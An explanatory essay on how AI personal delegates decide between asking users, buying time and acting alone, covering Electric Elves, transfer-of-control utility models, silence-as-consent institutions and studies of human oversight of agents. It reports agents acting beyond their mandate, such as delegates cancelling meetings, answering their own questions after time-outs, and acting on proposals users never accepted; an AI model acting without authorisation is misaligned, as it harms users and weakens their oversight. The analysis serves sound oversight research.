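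When a decision came up, the first version of Friday asked the user what to do and whether it should make such decisions alone in future. From the answers it learned one set of rules for predicting the user's choice and another for when to ask. If the rules required it to ask, it waited for an answer with no time limit. The question was often whether the user would get to a meeting on time, so when the user didn't answer, colleagues were left waiting in the meeting room.

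The group then added a time-out. If the user didn't reply within five minutes, Friday acted on its own. This helped at first, but once the delegates ran day and night, there were some dramatic failures:

- Pynadath's delegate cancelled the group's weekly research meeting, because the time-out forced it to decide and it decided wrongly.
- Tambe's delegate volunteered him for a talk he didn't want to give. It had generalised too far from a few examples, and it acted when the time-out expired.
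- Tambe's delegate also cancelled a meeting with the director of his division, again because it had over-generalised.
- Another delegate delayed one meeting almost 50 times, by five minutes each time. It was applying a learned rule correctly, but the rule left out the nuisance to everyone else.

The delegate had asked because the user was better placed to decide. When the user did not answer within five minutes, the time-out let the delegate decide anyway, although its prediction was no better than when it asked.

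### Asking, buying time and taking the decision back

Scerri and colleagues replaced the fixed time-out with a planned sequence of steps, which they call a transfer-of-control strategy. H hands the decision to the human user, A leaves it to the agent, and D changes the arrangements to gain time, for instance by delaying the meeting. H(5)A means "ask the user, wait up to five minutes, then decide alone", which is the rule the agent was following when it cancelled the research meeting. HDHA means "ask, gain time, ask again, then decide alone". A sequence can also include other people, so a user could name a partner for the delegate to ask next.

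To compare sequences, the delegate calculates the expected utility of each from four inputs:

- how good each party's decision is likely to be, counting the harm from a wrong one
- how likely each party is to answer by a given time
- how much harm the delay does
- what it costs to buy time, and how much time that gains.

For a sequence that asks the user and takes the decision back after T minutes, the expected utility is:

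EU = ∫ P(t) × (Q_H − W(t)) dt + S(T) × (Q_A − W(T)), with t running from 0 to T

Q_H is the value of the user's decision, Q_A is the value of the delegate's, and W(t) is the loss from waiting t minutes. P(t) is the probability density of an answer at time t, and S(T) is the probability that the user is still silent at T. The integral covers the case where the user answers in time, and the last term covers the case where they don't.

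In the simplest version of the model, the user is equally likely to answer in any minute, at a rate r. Differentiating with respect to T shows that the delegate should keep waiting as long as the harm from one more minute of delay is less than r × (Q_H − Q_A). The condition for bounded deferral is similar, but it determines when to interrupt the user.

Electric Elves users took five minutes on average to answer at their workstations and an hour on a handheld. If the user's decision is worth 10 and the delegate's is worth 4, the delegate should wait for someone at a workstation until another minute of delay reduces the value by 1.2. For someone with only a handheld, it should stop waiting when the reduction reaches 0.1. A delegate should therefore wait longer for a user who normally answers quickly, which a fixed five-minute limit doesn't allow for.

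If each minute of delay does as much harm as the last, and the user stays equally likely to answer, the case for waiting rather than deciding alone doesn't change. A delegate that was right to ask therefore has no reason to take the decision back. A time-out makes sense when each minute of delay starts to do more harm, as it does once colleagues have gathered in a meeting room, or when the user becomes less likely to reply.

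Giving the user more time helps most when the chance of a reply is moderate. Extra time is probably wasted on a user who hardly ever replies and unnecessary for one who replies quickly. Scerri and colleagues also prove that no single number of delays is best in every situation. In Electric Elves, the penalty for delaying the same meeting rose with each delay, and the new planner did not allow a fourth. It would also choose one long delay over many short ones, which prevents a repeat of the case where one meeting was moved almost 50 times.

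### A worked example

A conference organiser needs to know by 5 p.m. whether the user will give a talk. The user's own decision is worth 10 and the delegate's guess is worth 4. If nobody answers by the deadline, the user loses 10. The user has a 0.6 chance of replying in time. The delegate can also ask the organiser for an extension, which would lose 1 in goodwill but give the user another 0.6 chance to reply.

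| What the delegate does | Notation | Its guess is worth 4 | Its guess is worth −20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waits for the user | H | 2 | 2 |
| Decides at once | A | 4 | −20 |
| Asks, then decides | HA | 7.6 | −2 |
| Asks, gets an extension, asks again, then decides | HDHA | 8.64 | 4.8 |
| Asks, gets an extension, asks again, never decides | HDH | 6.4 | 6.4 |

Waiting gives 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2. Asking and then deciding gives 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 4 = 7.6. With the extension, the delegate reaches the second round only if the user misses the first, so the value is 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−1 + 7.6) = 8.64.

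The right-hand column might apply if a wrong "yes" commits the user to a week abroad. Deciding after a time-out is now worth −2, which is worse than waiting. Buying time raises the value to 4.8. The best sequence, at 6.4, also buys time but never lets the delegate decide, because guessing (−20) is worse than missing the deadline (−10).

If the user still has not replied at the end, the delegate should decide only if its own decision is worth more than no decision. An extension is worth at most the chance of a reply multiplied by the value a reply would add. Suppose the chance of a reply is 0.6 and a reply is worth 10. If the delegate's guess is worth 4, the extension is worth at most 0.6 × (10 − 4) = 3.6. If the alternative is a missed deadline, valued at −10, the extension is worth at most 0.6 × (10 + 10) = 12.

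These figures are correct only if the user is as likely to reply the second time as the first. But someone who missed the first question may be on a plane until midnight, so an extension to 6 p.m. would be useless. If a guess is worth 4 and asking for an extension subtracts 1, the extension is worthwhile only if the chance of a reply is above one in six. The delegate should therefore ask the organiser to extend the deadline until after the user is next free. This request is a message to an outsider, so the user's mandate has to allow it.

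In Scerri and colleagues' calculations for Electric Elves, the effect of asking the user or adding a delay depended on the meeting. For a small meeting with the user in the office, asking and then deciding scored 41.9, deciding at once scored 14.8, and waiting indefinitely scored −277. Adding a delay raised the top score only slightly, to 42.05. For a large meeting where the user was away and had only a passive part, asking and then deciding scored 14.6, the same as deciding at once, and adding a delay cut the score to 7.7.

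### When a delegate stops asking

When Scerri and colleagues varied how much harm rescheduling a meeting would do, the delegate asked its user most often when the harm was moderate, because it was then least sure what to do. When rescheduling would do little harm, the delegate did it without asking. When it would do great harm, the delegate could rule it out, and it more often told the other attendees that the user wasn't coming.

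The delegate also asked most often when the penalty for keeping colleagues waiting was moderate. When the penalty was high, it again acted alone, even though its own decisions were poor, because it couldn't risk a slow reply. It also asked less as the user's average response time rose, and eventually stopped asking.

This follows from the calculation, but it is troubling for a personal delegate. If a user has a busy month and answers slowly, the delegate would decide more for them, perhaps on expensive matters, even though they never agreed to the change.

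Users of Electric Elves could prevent some of this by setting constraints that forbade or required an action or a situation. Some forbade their delegates to move meetings to lunchtime. A user who knew they would always answer when in their office could also forbid the delegate to decide alone if they were there at the time of a meeting. The planner discarded every sequence of actions that could break a prohibition, then chose the best of the rest. It also avoided steps that could lead to a situation where the user had forbidden every option.

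Together, the users wrote ten different constraints. Applying all ten removed 1,180 of the 2,760 situations in the meeting planner and cut the average number of options in the rest from 3.3 to 2.5. No single user was able or willing to write that many, so the delegates still relied heavily on estimates of how users would respond.

Over seven months, the delegates monitored nearly 700 meetings. For most users, the delegate made at least half of the delays on its own. Scerri and colleagues report that the earlier failures never recurred under the new planner, and that the remaining mistakes were typically ones such as asking a few minutes too early. The evidence comes from a small group that included the system's developers, and nobody ran the old and new versions side by side.

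The delegates also changed how people behaved. Some users came to meetings a minute or two early, in case their delegate decided they were late and delayed the meeting. *Electric Elves* (Tambe, Bowring and colleagues, 2008), a later account of what went wrong, lists privacy and social norms in offices among the project's main lessons.

Some decisions don't need elaborate planning. The delegates also held auctions to choose speakers for research meetings, and a human team leader could step in. The costs and the pattern of bids were much the same each time, so the developers could replace the planner with three lines of code that gave the leader some time to choose and then chose automatically. In tests on past auctions, both versions closed the bidding within a few hours of each other. A personal delegate could likewise use one fixed rule for a question that comes up every week with the same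 stakes.

### Time-outs in current agents

Programming agents now face the same choice between waiting and acting. *make claude code wait for your answer again* describes how Claude Code started answering its own questions if the user didn't reply within 60 seconds. The writer noticed only on returning, after it had picked an answer and carried on. Like a short undo window, this timeout gives a user who has walked away almost no chance to respond. The feature is now opt-in.

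A time-out can also leave a false record. In a forum post, *Increase the timeout for Ask Questions*, a user of the programming tool Cursor complains that it asks up to ten questions at once and moves on before they can finish answering. They lost the answers they had already written, and the model was told that they had chosen to skip the questions. A delegate should record silence as "no answer" rather than "skipped", which suggests that the user saw the question and didn't care.

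By default, OpenClaw, the agent from the study of students' emails, blocks a command that needs approval if it can't reach a screen where it can ask the user, according to OpenClaw's *Exec approvals*. A user can change this setting to allow the command instead. If the request reaches the user but no decision arrives in time, OpenClaw also treats that as a denial.

Blocking works well for a shell command that the user can run later. It is less safe for an errand with a deadline, because doing nothing left colleagues waiting in the meeting room.

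A delegate can keep working while a question is open. *Agent-First Tool API* (2026) describes a design for business agents that saves the exact request awaiting approval and lets the agent continue with other tasks. When the approval arrives, the system carries out the saved request, so the agent can't change the details in the meantime. If the user says no after the delegate has acted, the delegate should treat the reply as a request to undo the action.

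*AutoSwarm* (2026), a system that coordinates groups of agents, keeps a question open after its time limit and doesn't treat silence as acceptance. It can pass the question to the waiting agent's superior. A personal delegate's user has no superior, but could name an assistant or partner to answer certain questions. AutoSwarm also checks for circular waiting before it lets an agent wait. A personal delegate would be in this situation if it waited for its user to choose a date while the user waited for it to list the free dates.

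### Institutions that treat silence as consent

Some institutions treat silence as consent. Contributors to the Apache Software Foundation's open-source projects use a method called lazy consensus. A contributor announces a plan on a public mailing list and goes ahead if nobody objects within a set time, usually 72 hours. *Lazy Consensus*, the guidance for one of these projects, Apache Airavata, explains that 72 hours allows for different time zones and people's other commitments.

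The Apache Software Foundation limits its use of lazy consensus, in which silence counts as agreement. Its *How Apache Projects Use Consensus* reserves voting for decisions that are important, binding and hard to reverse, such as releasing a new version. Where a project requires review before anyone changes the code, lazy consensus can't replace that review.

The UK Parliament treats silence as consent to some laws. Under the negative procedure, a minister signs a statutory instrument, a kind of secondary legislation, and it becomes law without a vote. UK Parliament's *Negative procedure* explains that either House can annul it, usually within 40 days. The House of Commons last did so in 1979.

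Objecting is difficult, so that record doesn't show that MPs have approved of every instrument since. An MP has to table a motion, known as a prayer, and Parliament is unlikely to debate a backbencher's motion unless many colleagues sign it. Even if a committee debates the motion, the government doesn't have to make time for a vote in the full House, according to the UK Parliament's procedural guide.

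European consumer law does not treat silence as consent. In what lawyers call inertia selling, a trader might send someone a set of knives they never ordered, with a bill, and count on them to pay because returning the knives is a nuisance. Under Article 27 of *Directive 2011/83/EU of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2011), a consumer who doesn't respond has not consented and owes nothing. Irish law goes further and lets the recipient treat the goods as an unconditional gift (Irish Statute Book), so the trader bears the loss.

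| | Apache lazy consensus | UK negative procedure | Unsolicited goods in the EU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can object | Anyone on a public mailing list | Either House of Parliament | The consumer, who doesn't need to |
| Time allowed | Usually 72 hours | Usually 40 days | No time limit applies |
| What an objection takes | An email with a reason | A successful motion | Nothing |
| Result of silence | The plan goes ahead | The law stands | The consumer owes nothing |

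Apache's contributors take part in a project with a published convention that treats silence as consent. The recipient of the knives never agreed to one. Apache also has many potential objectors. If 20 people each have a 10% chance of noticing a bad plan, and they notice independently, the chance that at least one of them notices is 88%. A delegate has only one user, so the chance is 10%.

European law has sometimes allowed an existing agreement to continue when someone stays silent. An older EU directive, in the version that Better Regulation lists as current until June 2026, did not count silence as consent to unsolicited supplies, but it let countries allow the tacit renewal of distance contracts. Similarly, a delegate might keep a weekly tennis booking going if the user doesn't reply, but not sign them up for a new club.

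### When a delegate may rely on silence

A user's silence is meaningful only if the user has received the notice. Scerri and colleagues point out that an agent that asks by email may not know whether the user has read the message. A delegate shouldn't count a notice as received if it was sent to a phone that is switched off, and it should try another channel if the matter is urgent.

The user also needs enough time to respond. UK Parliament's *Made negative Motion (prayer) to stop the instrument being law withdrawn* describes a 40-day countdown that pauses when both Houses are away. A delegate can likewise pause its countdown while the user is on a flight or on holiday.

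Finally, objecting must be easy. Apache expects objectors to give a legitimate reason, which is sensible when they are blocking someone else's work. But a delegate acts in its user's name, so the user should be able to say no with one tap and without an explanation. If they have to find a setting three menus down, they may stay silent about an action they dislike.

Even then, silence may be weak evidence of what the user wants. Suppose a delegate is 90% sure its user wants an action. With a four-hour undo window, the user in the earlier example would catch about 37% of mistakes if they noticed half of those they looked at. Silence would then raise the delegate's certainty only to 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.1 × 0.63), or 93%. If the user caught 90% of mistakes, silence would raise it to 99%. Both figures assume that the user never objects to an action they want.

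Being more certain of what the user wants still doesn't give the delegate authority to act, but the user can grant that authority in a standing mandate, such as "if I don't answer within one working day, accept meetings with my own team". In the same mandate, the user can specify that silence means "no" for non-refundable bookings and for anything new.

Without such a mandate, the delegate has to remember that the user has not agreed to a proposal they left unanswered. *Knowing the User Is Not Knowing What We Established* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests whether personal agents can do this. In its main example, an assistant offers to decline all future sales pitches without consulting the user. One user accepts, while another changes the subject. When a sales pitch arrives weeks later, the assistant should decline it for the first user and ask the second.

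The researchers built 160 such scenarios and tested four models with several memory systems. A pair of cases counted as correct only if the agent acted when the user had accepted the offer and asked when the user had ignored it. The best combinations of model and memory system did this in only 23% of pairs. Some of the failures were needless questions, which do less harm than unauthorised actions. But one model, Qwen3.8-Flash with a memory system called Mem0, acted on 26% of the ignored proposals. When the researchers added the text of the proposals to its memory without the user's response, the share rose to 53%.

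When the memory also recorded whether the user had accepted, Qwen's share of correct pairs rose from 9% to 34% and a DeepSeek model's from 7% to 41%, but a Gemini model stayed near zero. These were small, fast models, and larger ones might do better. Chen and colleagues also built an add-on that stores the status of each arrangement and checks it before any consequential action, which improved results in every set-up they tested. For a personal delegate, the entry might read "offered to decline sales pitches on 3 May, no answer", so that the delegate asks the user when the next pitch arrives.

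## Which design costs the user least for which kind of action?

Asking takes up the user's time, and not asking lets more mistakes through. To compare designs that trade one against the other, it helps to express both in the same unit. The formula below uses minutes of the user's time. It is an illustration made up for this comparison, not a result from published research:

cost per action = attention + delay + q × [(1 − c) × L + c × R]

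Attention is the average time the user spends per action, and delay is the harm from waiting for an answer. q is the chance that the user doesn't want the action, and c, the catch rate, is the share of unwanted actions that the user catches. L is the loss if an unwanted action stands, and R is the loss if the user catches it and it has to be repaired. Money converts to time at an assumed $30 an hour, so a $20 loss counts as 40 minutes.

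Suppose the user doesn't want 5% of the actions, and each unwanted one costs 40 minutes if it stands:

| Design | Attention | Delay | Catch rate | Repair | Cost per action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Act alone | 0 | 0 | 0 | – | 2.0 |
| Ask an attentive user | 1 | 0 | 60% | 0 | 1.8 |
| Ask an inattentive user | 1 | 0 | 13.6% | 0 | 2.7 |
| Notice with undo | 0.2 | 0 | 40% | 2 | 1.44 |
| Batched question | 0.5 | 0.3 | 60% | 0 | 1.6 |

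If the delegate acts alone, a 5% chance of a mistake that loses the user 40 minutes gives an expected loss of 0.05 × 40 = 2.0 minutes. Asking first takes a minute, but an attentive user stops 60% of the mistakes, which reduces the expected loss to 0.05 × 0.4 × 40 = 0.8 minutes and brings the total to 1.8. At the 13.6% catch rate from Anthropic's study of planted commands, the minute spent on each request prevents an average loss of only 16 seconds, so asking an inattentive user is worse than not asking.

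In general, a design is better than letting the delegate act alone only if attention + delay is less than q × c × (L − R). A notice with undo does best here because it takes 12 seconds, although the user catches fewer mistakes with it than with a question.

For a $1,000 booking that nobody can reverse, the loss from a mistake is 2,000 minutes. The expected loss is 100 minutes if the delegate acts alone, 41 if it asks an attentive user and 87 if it asks an inattentive one, including the minute spent on the question. A notice saves nothing because the booking can't be undone. The benefit of asking depends almost entirely on how often the user catches a mistake, since the minute it takes is small next to the possible loss.

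The formula also applies to drafts and mandates. A draft takes the user about as long as a batched question, since the eye doctors spent an average of 28 seconds on each draft. A mandate spreads one review over many actions. If the user spends five minutes each quarter reviewing a grocery mandate that covers 78 purchases, the review takes about 4 seconds per purchase. The delegate then acts alone, but the spending limit caps L.

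### Which inputs come from experiments

Only the two catch rates for asking are measurements. The 60% comes from Yan's experiment, *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, and using the same rate for batched questions is a guess. The 40% for notices is close to the 37% calculated earlier for a four-hour undo window, which also rests on assumptions. Microsoft's participants caught 54% of wrong answers, but they spent almost four minutes on each answer. The error rate, the losses and the cost of delay are assumptions.

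Users may even value the delay. In a study by Oh and colleagues, 64.4% of participants preferred to have help prepared while they were away, even when it needed 10 minutes of review and didn't conflict with any deadline.

The ranking depends most on how much of the user's attention each question takes. Yan's participants needed about 8 seconds per request, but they had nothing else to do. At 8 seconds, asking totals 0.93 minutes per action, the lowest in the table. If each question interrupts other work and takes 4 minutes, as in the earlier example of batched review, asking totals 4.8 minutes, the highest. Asking beats a notice only if each question takes less than 38 seconds, including the time to get back to work.

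The result for notices is more robust. Notices still burden the user less than questions answered attentively, as long as the user catches at least 21% of the mistakes.

The error rate can also change the ranking. With the loss still at 40 minutes:

| Design | 1% unwanted | 5% unwanted | 10% unwanted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act alone | 0.40 | 2.00 | 4.00 |
| Ask an attentive user | 1.16 | 1.80 | 2.60 |
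| Notice with undo | 0.45 | 1.44 | 2.68 |
| Batched question | 0.96 | 1.60 | 2.40 |

A delegate can often identify its doubtful predictions, so it can use a different q for two actions of the same type. In the batched-review example, 12 of the week's 40 actions were doubtful, and they accounted for three of the four mistakes. The error rate was 25% for the doubtful actions and under 4% for the other 28. If a mistake loses the user 40 minutes, the doubtful actions belong in a batch and the rest need only a notice.

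For a given error rate, the formula also gives the losses at which the best design changes:

| Cheapest design | Loss, 5% unwanted | Loss, 10% unwanted |
|---|---|---|
| Act alone | Under 12 min | Under 7 min |
| Notice with undo | 12 to 56 min | 7 to 26 min |
| Batched question | Over 56 min | Over 26 min |

If the question can't wait, asking at once is better than a notice above 76 minutes at the 5% rate and above 36 minutes at the 10% rate.

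### Why measured catch rates differ so much

Anthropic's testers refused 13.6% of dangerous commands, while Yan's participants refused about 60% of overreaching actions. The tasks differed in many ways that could affect attention. The testers were busy coding and had to recognise a single dangerous line of code, in some cases after more than 50 harmless prompts. Yan's participants only had to supervise. They read plain-language descriptions, and more than a third of the actions went beyond the request.

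Yan's participants who approved actions one by one still let through 94.1% of the actions the task needed, so they weren't simply refusing more of everything.

Catch rates also varied widely by action. Of the 34 people who approved every action individually, 27 (79%) refused to let the assistant post publicly that they were travelling, but only 4 (12%) refused a phone call to the airport to confirm the flight. The catch rates for the other five overreaching actions were between 65% and 68%. Catch rates therefore differed more between actions, with the same people using the same screen, than between the two studies.

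Nobody had asked for the phone call, but it looked helpful, and some participants may have welcomed it. Many of a personal delegate's mistakes will also be unrequested actions that look helpful. An unwanted dinner invitation is more like the phone call than the public post, so 60% is probably too high an estimate for it, even if the user reads every word.

The same user can also be less careful when a deadline is near. Salerno and colleagues found that how closely programmers watched an agent depended on the risk, the importance of the task, their trust in the agent and the time pressure.

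A user could measure their own catch rate. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), a framework for organisations that deploy agents, recommends adding known errors to the requests that reviewers see and counting how many they stop. It also recommends a maximum workload per reviewer for each level of risk. One person would collect results slowly. With one planted mistake a month, a user who caught 7 of 12 in a year could have a true catch rate anywhere from about 32% to 81%. Each test would also use some of the user's attention.

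*From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026), a review of AI agents, says tests of human oversight should measure detection, time, mental effort and how well people recover from mistakes. These cover most of the formula's inputs. The review also says that a person approving a high-level plan can't catch a small error in one step, so a catch rate for plans may not hold for individual actions.

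### The closest thing to a head-to-head test

Yan's experiment also comes closest to directly comparing several designs. Under the formula, its results favour the design with the most questions.

| | Approving every action | AI sorting | User-written rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time spent in the simulated day | 2.4 min | 2.0 min | 2.1 min |
| Overreaching actions that went through, of 7 | 2.8 | 3.2 | 4.2 |

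Approving every action took 22 seconds longer than AI sorting and stopped 0.4 more overreaching actions per person. That is worth the time if the harm from an overreaching action is worse than losing about a minute. The case for approving every action over user-written rules is stronger, since it took 13 seconds longer and stopped 1.4 more overreaching actions per person.

The small gap between the first two designs may be due to chance. The test conditions also favored constant approval, because the day lasted only a couple of minutes, requests didn't interrupt anything, and overreach was common enough to keep people looking for it. Yan didn't test drafts, undo windows, batched questions or notices, but suggests that others try a short countdown during which the user could cancel a reversible action.

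### Giving each kind of action a design

In the example week of 40 actions, the delegate is wrong one time in ten. The formula uses a number for each kind of mistake, and these numbers are guesses that a real user should replace.

A misplaced calendar entry might lose the user 20 minutes if nobody corrects it. The small purchases average $20, but an unwanted packet of coffee is still worth something, so the loss is perhaps $10, or 20 minutes. Eight of the 12 emails might only confirm appointments the user has already accepted, and the loss for each is 10 minutes. The other four commit the user to something new, and the loss for each is two hours. A non-refundable fare of $240 counts as 480 minutes.

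| Actions | Cheapest suitable design | Cost per week |
|---|---|---|
| 20 calendar changes | Standing mandate, with an undo window and a line in a daily summary | 30 min |
| 6 small purchases | Budget, with a line in the same summary while the order can be cancelled | 9 min |
| 8 routine confirmations | Standing mandate; the delegate sends them and keeps a log | 8 min |
| 4 emails that commit the user | Drafts for approval in a daily review | 22 min |
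| 2 non-refundable bookings | A separate question for each | 40 min |

This leaves two interruptions a week instead of 40. The user also spends about a minute a day, at a time they choose, on the summary and any waiting drafts. An email that can't wait for the daily review would add an interruption.

The total is about 109 minutes a week. Under the same assumptions, the total would be 204 minutes if the delegate acted alone on everything, and 122 if it asked about everything and the user caught 60% of the mistakes. If the user caught 13.6%, asking about everything would bring the total to 216 minutes, more than never asking.

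The mixture reduces the total burden on an attentive user by only 10% compared with asking about everything, but it cuts the attention required from 40 minutes to 9. A larger share of the remaining burden comes from mistakes that get through, so a user who hates mistakes more than questions could reasonably prefer to answer all 40 questions.

But the 122-minute figure assumes that the user still catches 60% while answering 40 questions a week. If that many questions lowered the rate to 50%, the figure would rise to 142 minutes. *Oversight Has a Capacity* makes the same point by treating a reviewer's attention as a limited supply that every request draws on. Its evidence comes from modelling, and it calls for a study with people.

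The two bookings account for 40 of the 109 minutes, so the time saved elsewhere is best spent on them. If the question included a consequence statement and the user caught 76% of mistakes, as participants did in the experiment by Hossain and colleagues, the weekly total would fall by another 15 minutes.

People seem to want a mixture like this. Of the 64 students Pochampally and colleagues surveyed, only 6% preferred to delegate fully to an automated system and 5% to keep full manual control.

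### Rules based on reversibility and stakes

Several recent frameworks assign oversight by type of action, without calculating the burden on users. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) describes three tiers. Low-risk reading goes ahead and is logged. Medium-risk operations go through checks on a server. External messages, payments, deletions, permission changes and software releases need fresh approval from the owner.

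That rule would produce at least 20 requests in the example week, for 12 emails, 6 purchases and 2 bookings. It treats a packet of coffee and a $1,000 flight alike because both are payments, while the formula separates them by the size of the loss. But the stricter rule has an advantage when someone is trying to manipulate the delegate, because an attacker picks the most harmful action available, which makes an average error rate a poor measure of the danger.

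*A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes a gate that first blocks whatever the user has forbidden, then allows whatever the user has permitted, and sends everything else to a person. The gate sorts actions by whether they can be undone and how much damage a mistake would do. If the categories are too coarse, the gate stops safe actions, and if they are too fine, someone has to keep updating them. Splitting the emails into confirmations and commitments removes eight requests a week. Splitting them again by recipient might remove one more, but the user would have to update the list for every new contact.

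Reversibility and damage don't account for how likely the delegate is to be wrong. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* partly fills this gap by recommending that unfamiliar and low-confidence actions also go to a person. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) is less prescriptive. It says that payments, deletions and messages may need different kinds of oversight, and that developers should explicitly assign one to each.

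*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* recommends relaxing approval as an agent proves reliable. How soon that makes sense depends heavily on the action. For calendar changes, even a notice stops being worthwhile once the error rate falls below about 2.8%. By a standard statistical rule, n actions in a row without a mistake support an error rate below 3/n with 95% confidence, so about 108 faultless changes would be enough. The delegate could make that many in five and a half weeks.

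For the $240 bookings, asking remains worthwhile until the delegate's error rate is below 1 in 288. Showing that the rate is that low would take 864 bookings without a mistake, or more than eight years at two a week. Both calculations assume that the user notices every mistake, but a clean record may partly reflect mistakes the user missed. A good record on calendar changes is also weak evidence that the delegate will book flights correctly.

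### Why the tiers should be written down

A capable model could weigh reversibility and stakes itself, without written rules. *DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026) tested how ten models do this, using 156 short scenarios. These include 48 matched pairs that differ in one feature, such as whether a file is moved to the trash or permanently deleted.

When an action was irreversible, the share of cases in which a model chose to act fell by 17 to 63 percentage points, depending on the model. Higher stakes lowered it by 0 to 65 points. Whether other people would see the result had almost no effect on most models, although the students whose agent emailed a professor cared a great deal about an action that was both irreversible and visible. These figures are rough because some of the paired cases differed in more than the intended feature.

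All ten models also asked the user less often when they carried out a task with simulated tools than when they judged a proposed action for the same task. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite asked in 47.5% of cases when judging and 4.2% when acting. The two settings differed in several ways, so the cause is unclear.

When a written policy determined the right answer, however, the three models tested were 97% to 100% accurate. These cases were simpler and didn't cover whole errands, but the contrast suggests that giving the delegate explicit tiers works better than telling it to use good judgment. Software outside the model still has to enforce the tiers, as the deleted inbox showed.

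### Good actions the user refuses or never authorised

The formula counts only the harm from unwanted actions, but a user who is asked will also refuse some actions they would have wanted. Yan's participants refused 5.9% of the necessary actions when they had to approve each one. If fixing each wrong refusal takes 5 minutes, this adds 0.28 minutes per action. In the first example, that raises the total for asking from 1.8 to 2.08 minutes, slightly more than the total for acting alone.

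More seriously, the formula leaves out authorisation. It assigns no penalty to an action that the user wanted but hadn't authorised. Yet people object to such actions even when they turn out well, as the students' delegation regret and the loss of trust in Oh and colleagues' study showed.

A notice with undo saves an attentive user 0.36 minutes compared with asking, and the user wants 95% of the actions. If acting without authority bothers the user only as much as losing 23 seconds would, asking becomes the less burdensome design.

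For this reason, the calendar changes and purchases in the example week come under a mandate as well as a notice. The user has already authorised that kind of action, so they need the notice only to catch mistakes. Without a mandate, the delegate should ask even if the formula favours acting.

### Losses that fall on other people

L also depends on whose time counts. If the delegate wrongly moves a meeting with five guests, the user may lose 20 minutes and each guest may lose 10. Counting the guests' time raises L from 20 minutes to 70. At the 10% error rate, that makes a batched question better than a notice for this change, or an immediate question if the change can't wait.

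If four of the 20 calendar changes involve groups like this, they should go into the daily review with the four drafts, for a total of eight decisions a week. Private reminders and one-to-one calls can stay under the mandate.

The delegate shouldn't count other people's time as zero by default, even though the user may not want to count it at full value. Meeting guests get no notice from the delegate and can't undo its actions. The models in DelegationBench hardly responded to visibility, so a delegate probably needs a written rule, such as "ask before moving any meeting with more than two guests".

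### Many mistakes with one cause

The formula adds up actions as if each mistake were independent, but one false belief can produce many mistakes. A delegate that wrongly assumes its user works on Friday afternoons may move five meetings there in a month. The average number of mistakes could be the same as if they were independent, but they would come in clusters, and five lost Friday afternoons may do more harm than five unrelated mistakes.

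A shared cause can also make mistakes easier to find. If the user has a 40% chance of noticing each wrong meeting, and the chances are independent, they have a 92% chance of noticing at least one of the five. The delegate can use that correction to find the other four if it recorded the assumption behind each change. If it fixes only the meeting the user corrects, the user has to find the others separately. If the notices never mention Friday afternoons, the user may miss all five for the same reason.

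Harm can also come from actions that are each acceptable alone, as when an agent copied raw invoice rows into a file and then sent the file to an approved auditor. Hossain and colleagues built an automated monitor that tracks where the contents of each file came from. It detected 69 of 80 violations that depended on earlier steps, but only 16 when they removed its record of those steps. A formula that evaluates actions one at a time also ignores earlier steps, so it can't replace limits on the combined result or a check of the whole errand.
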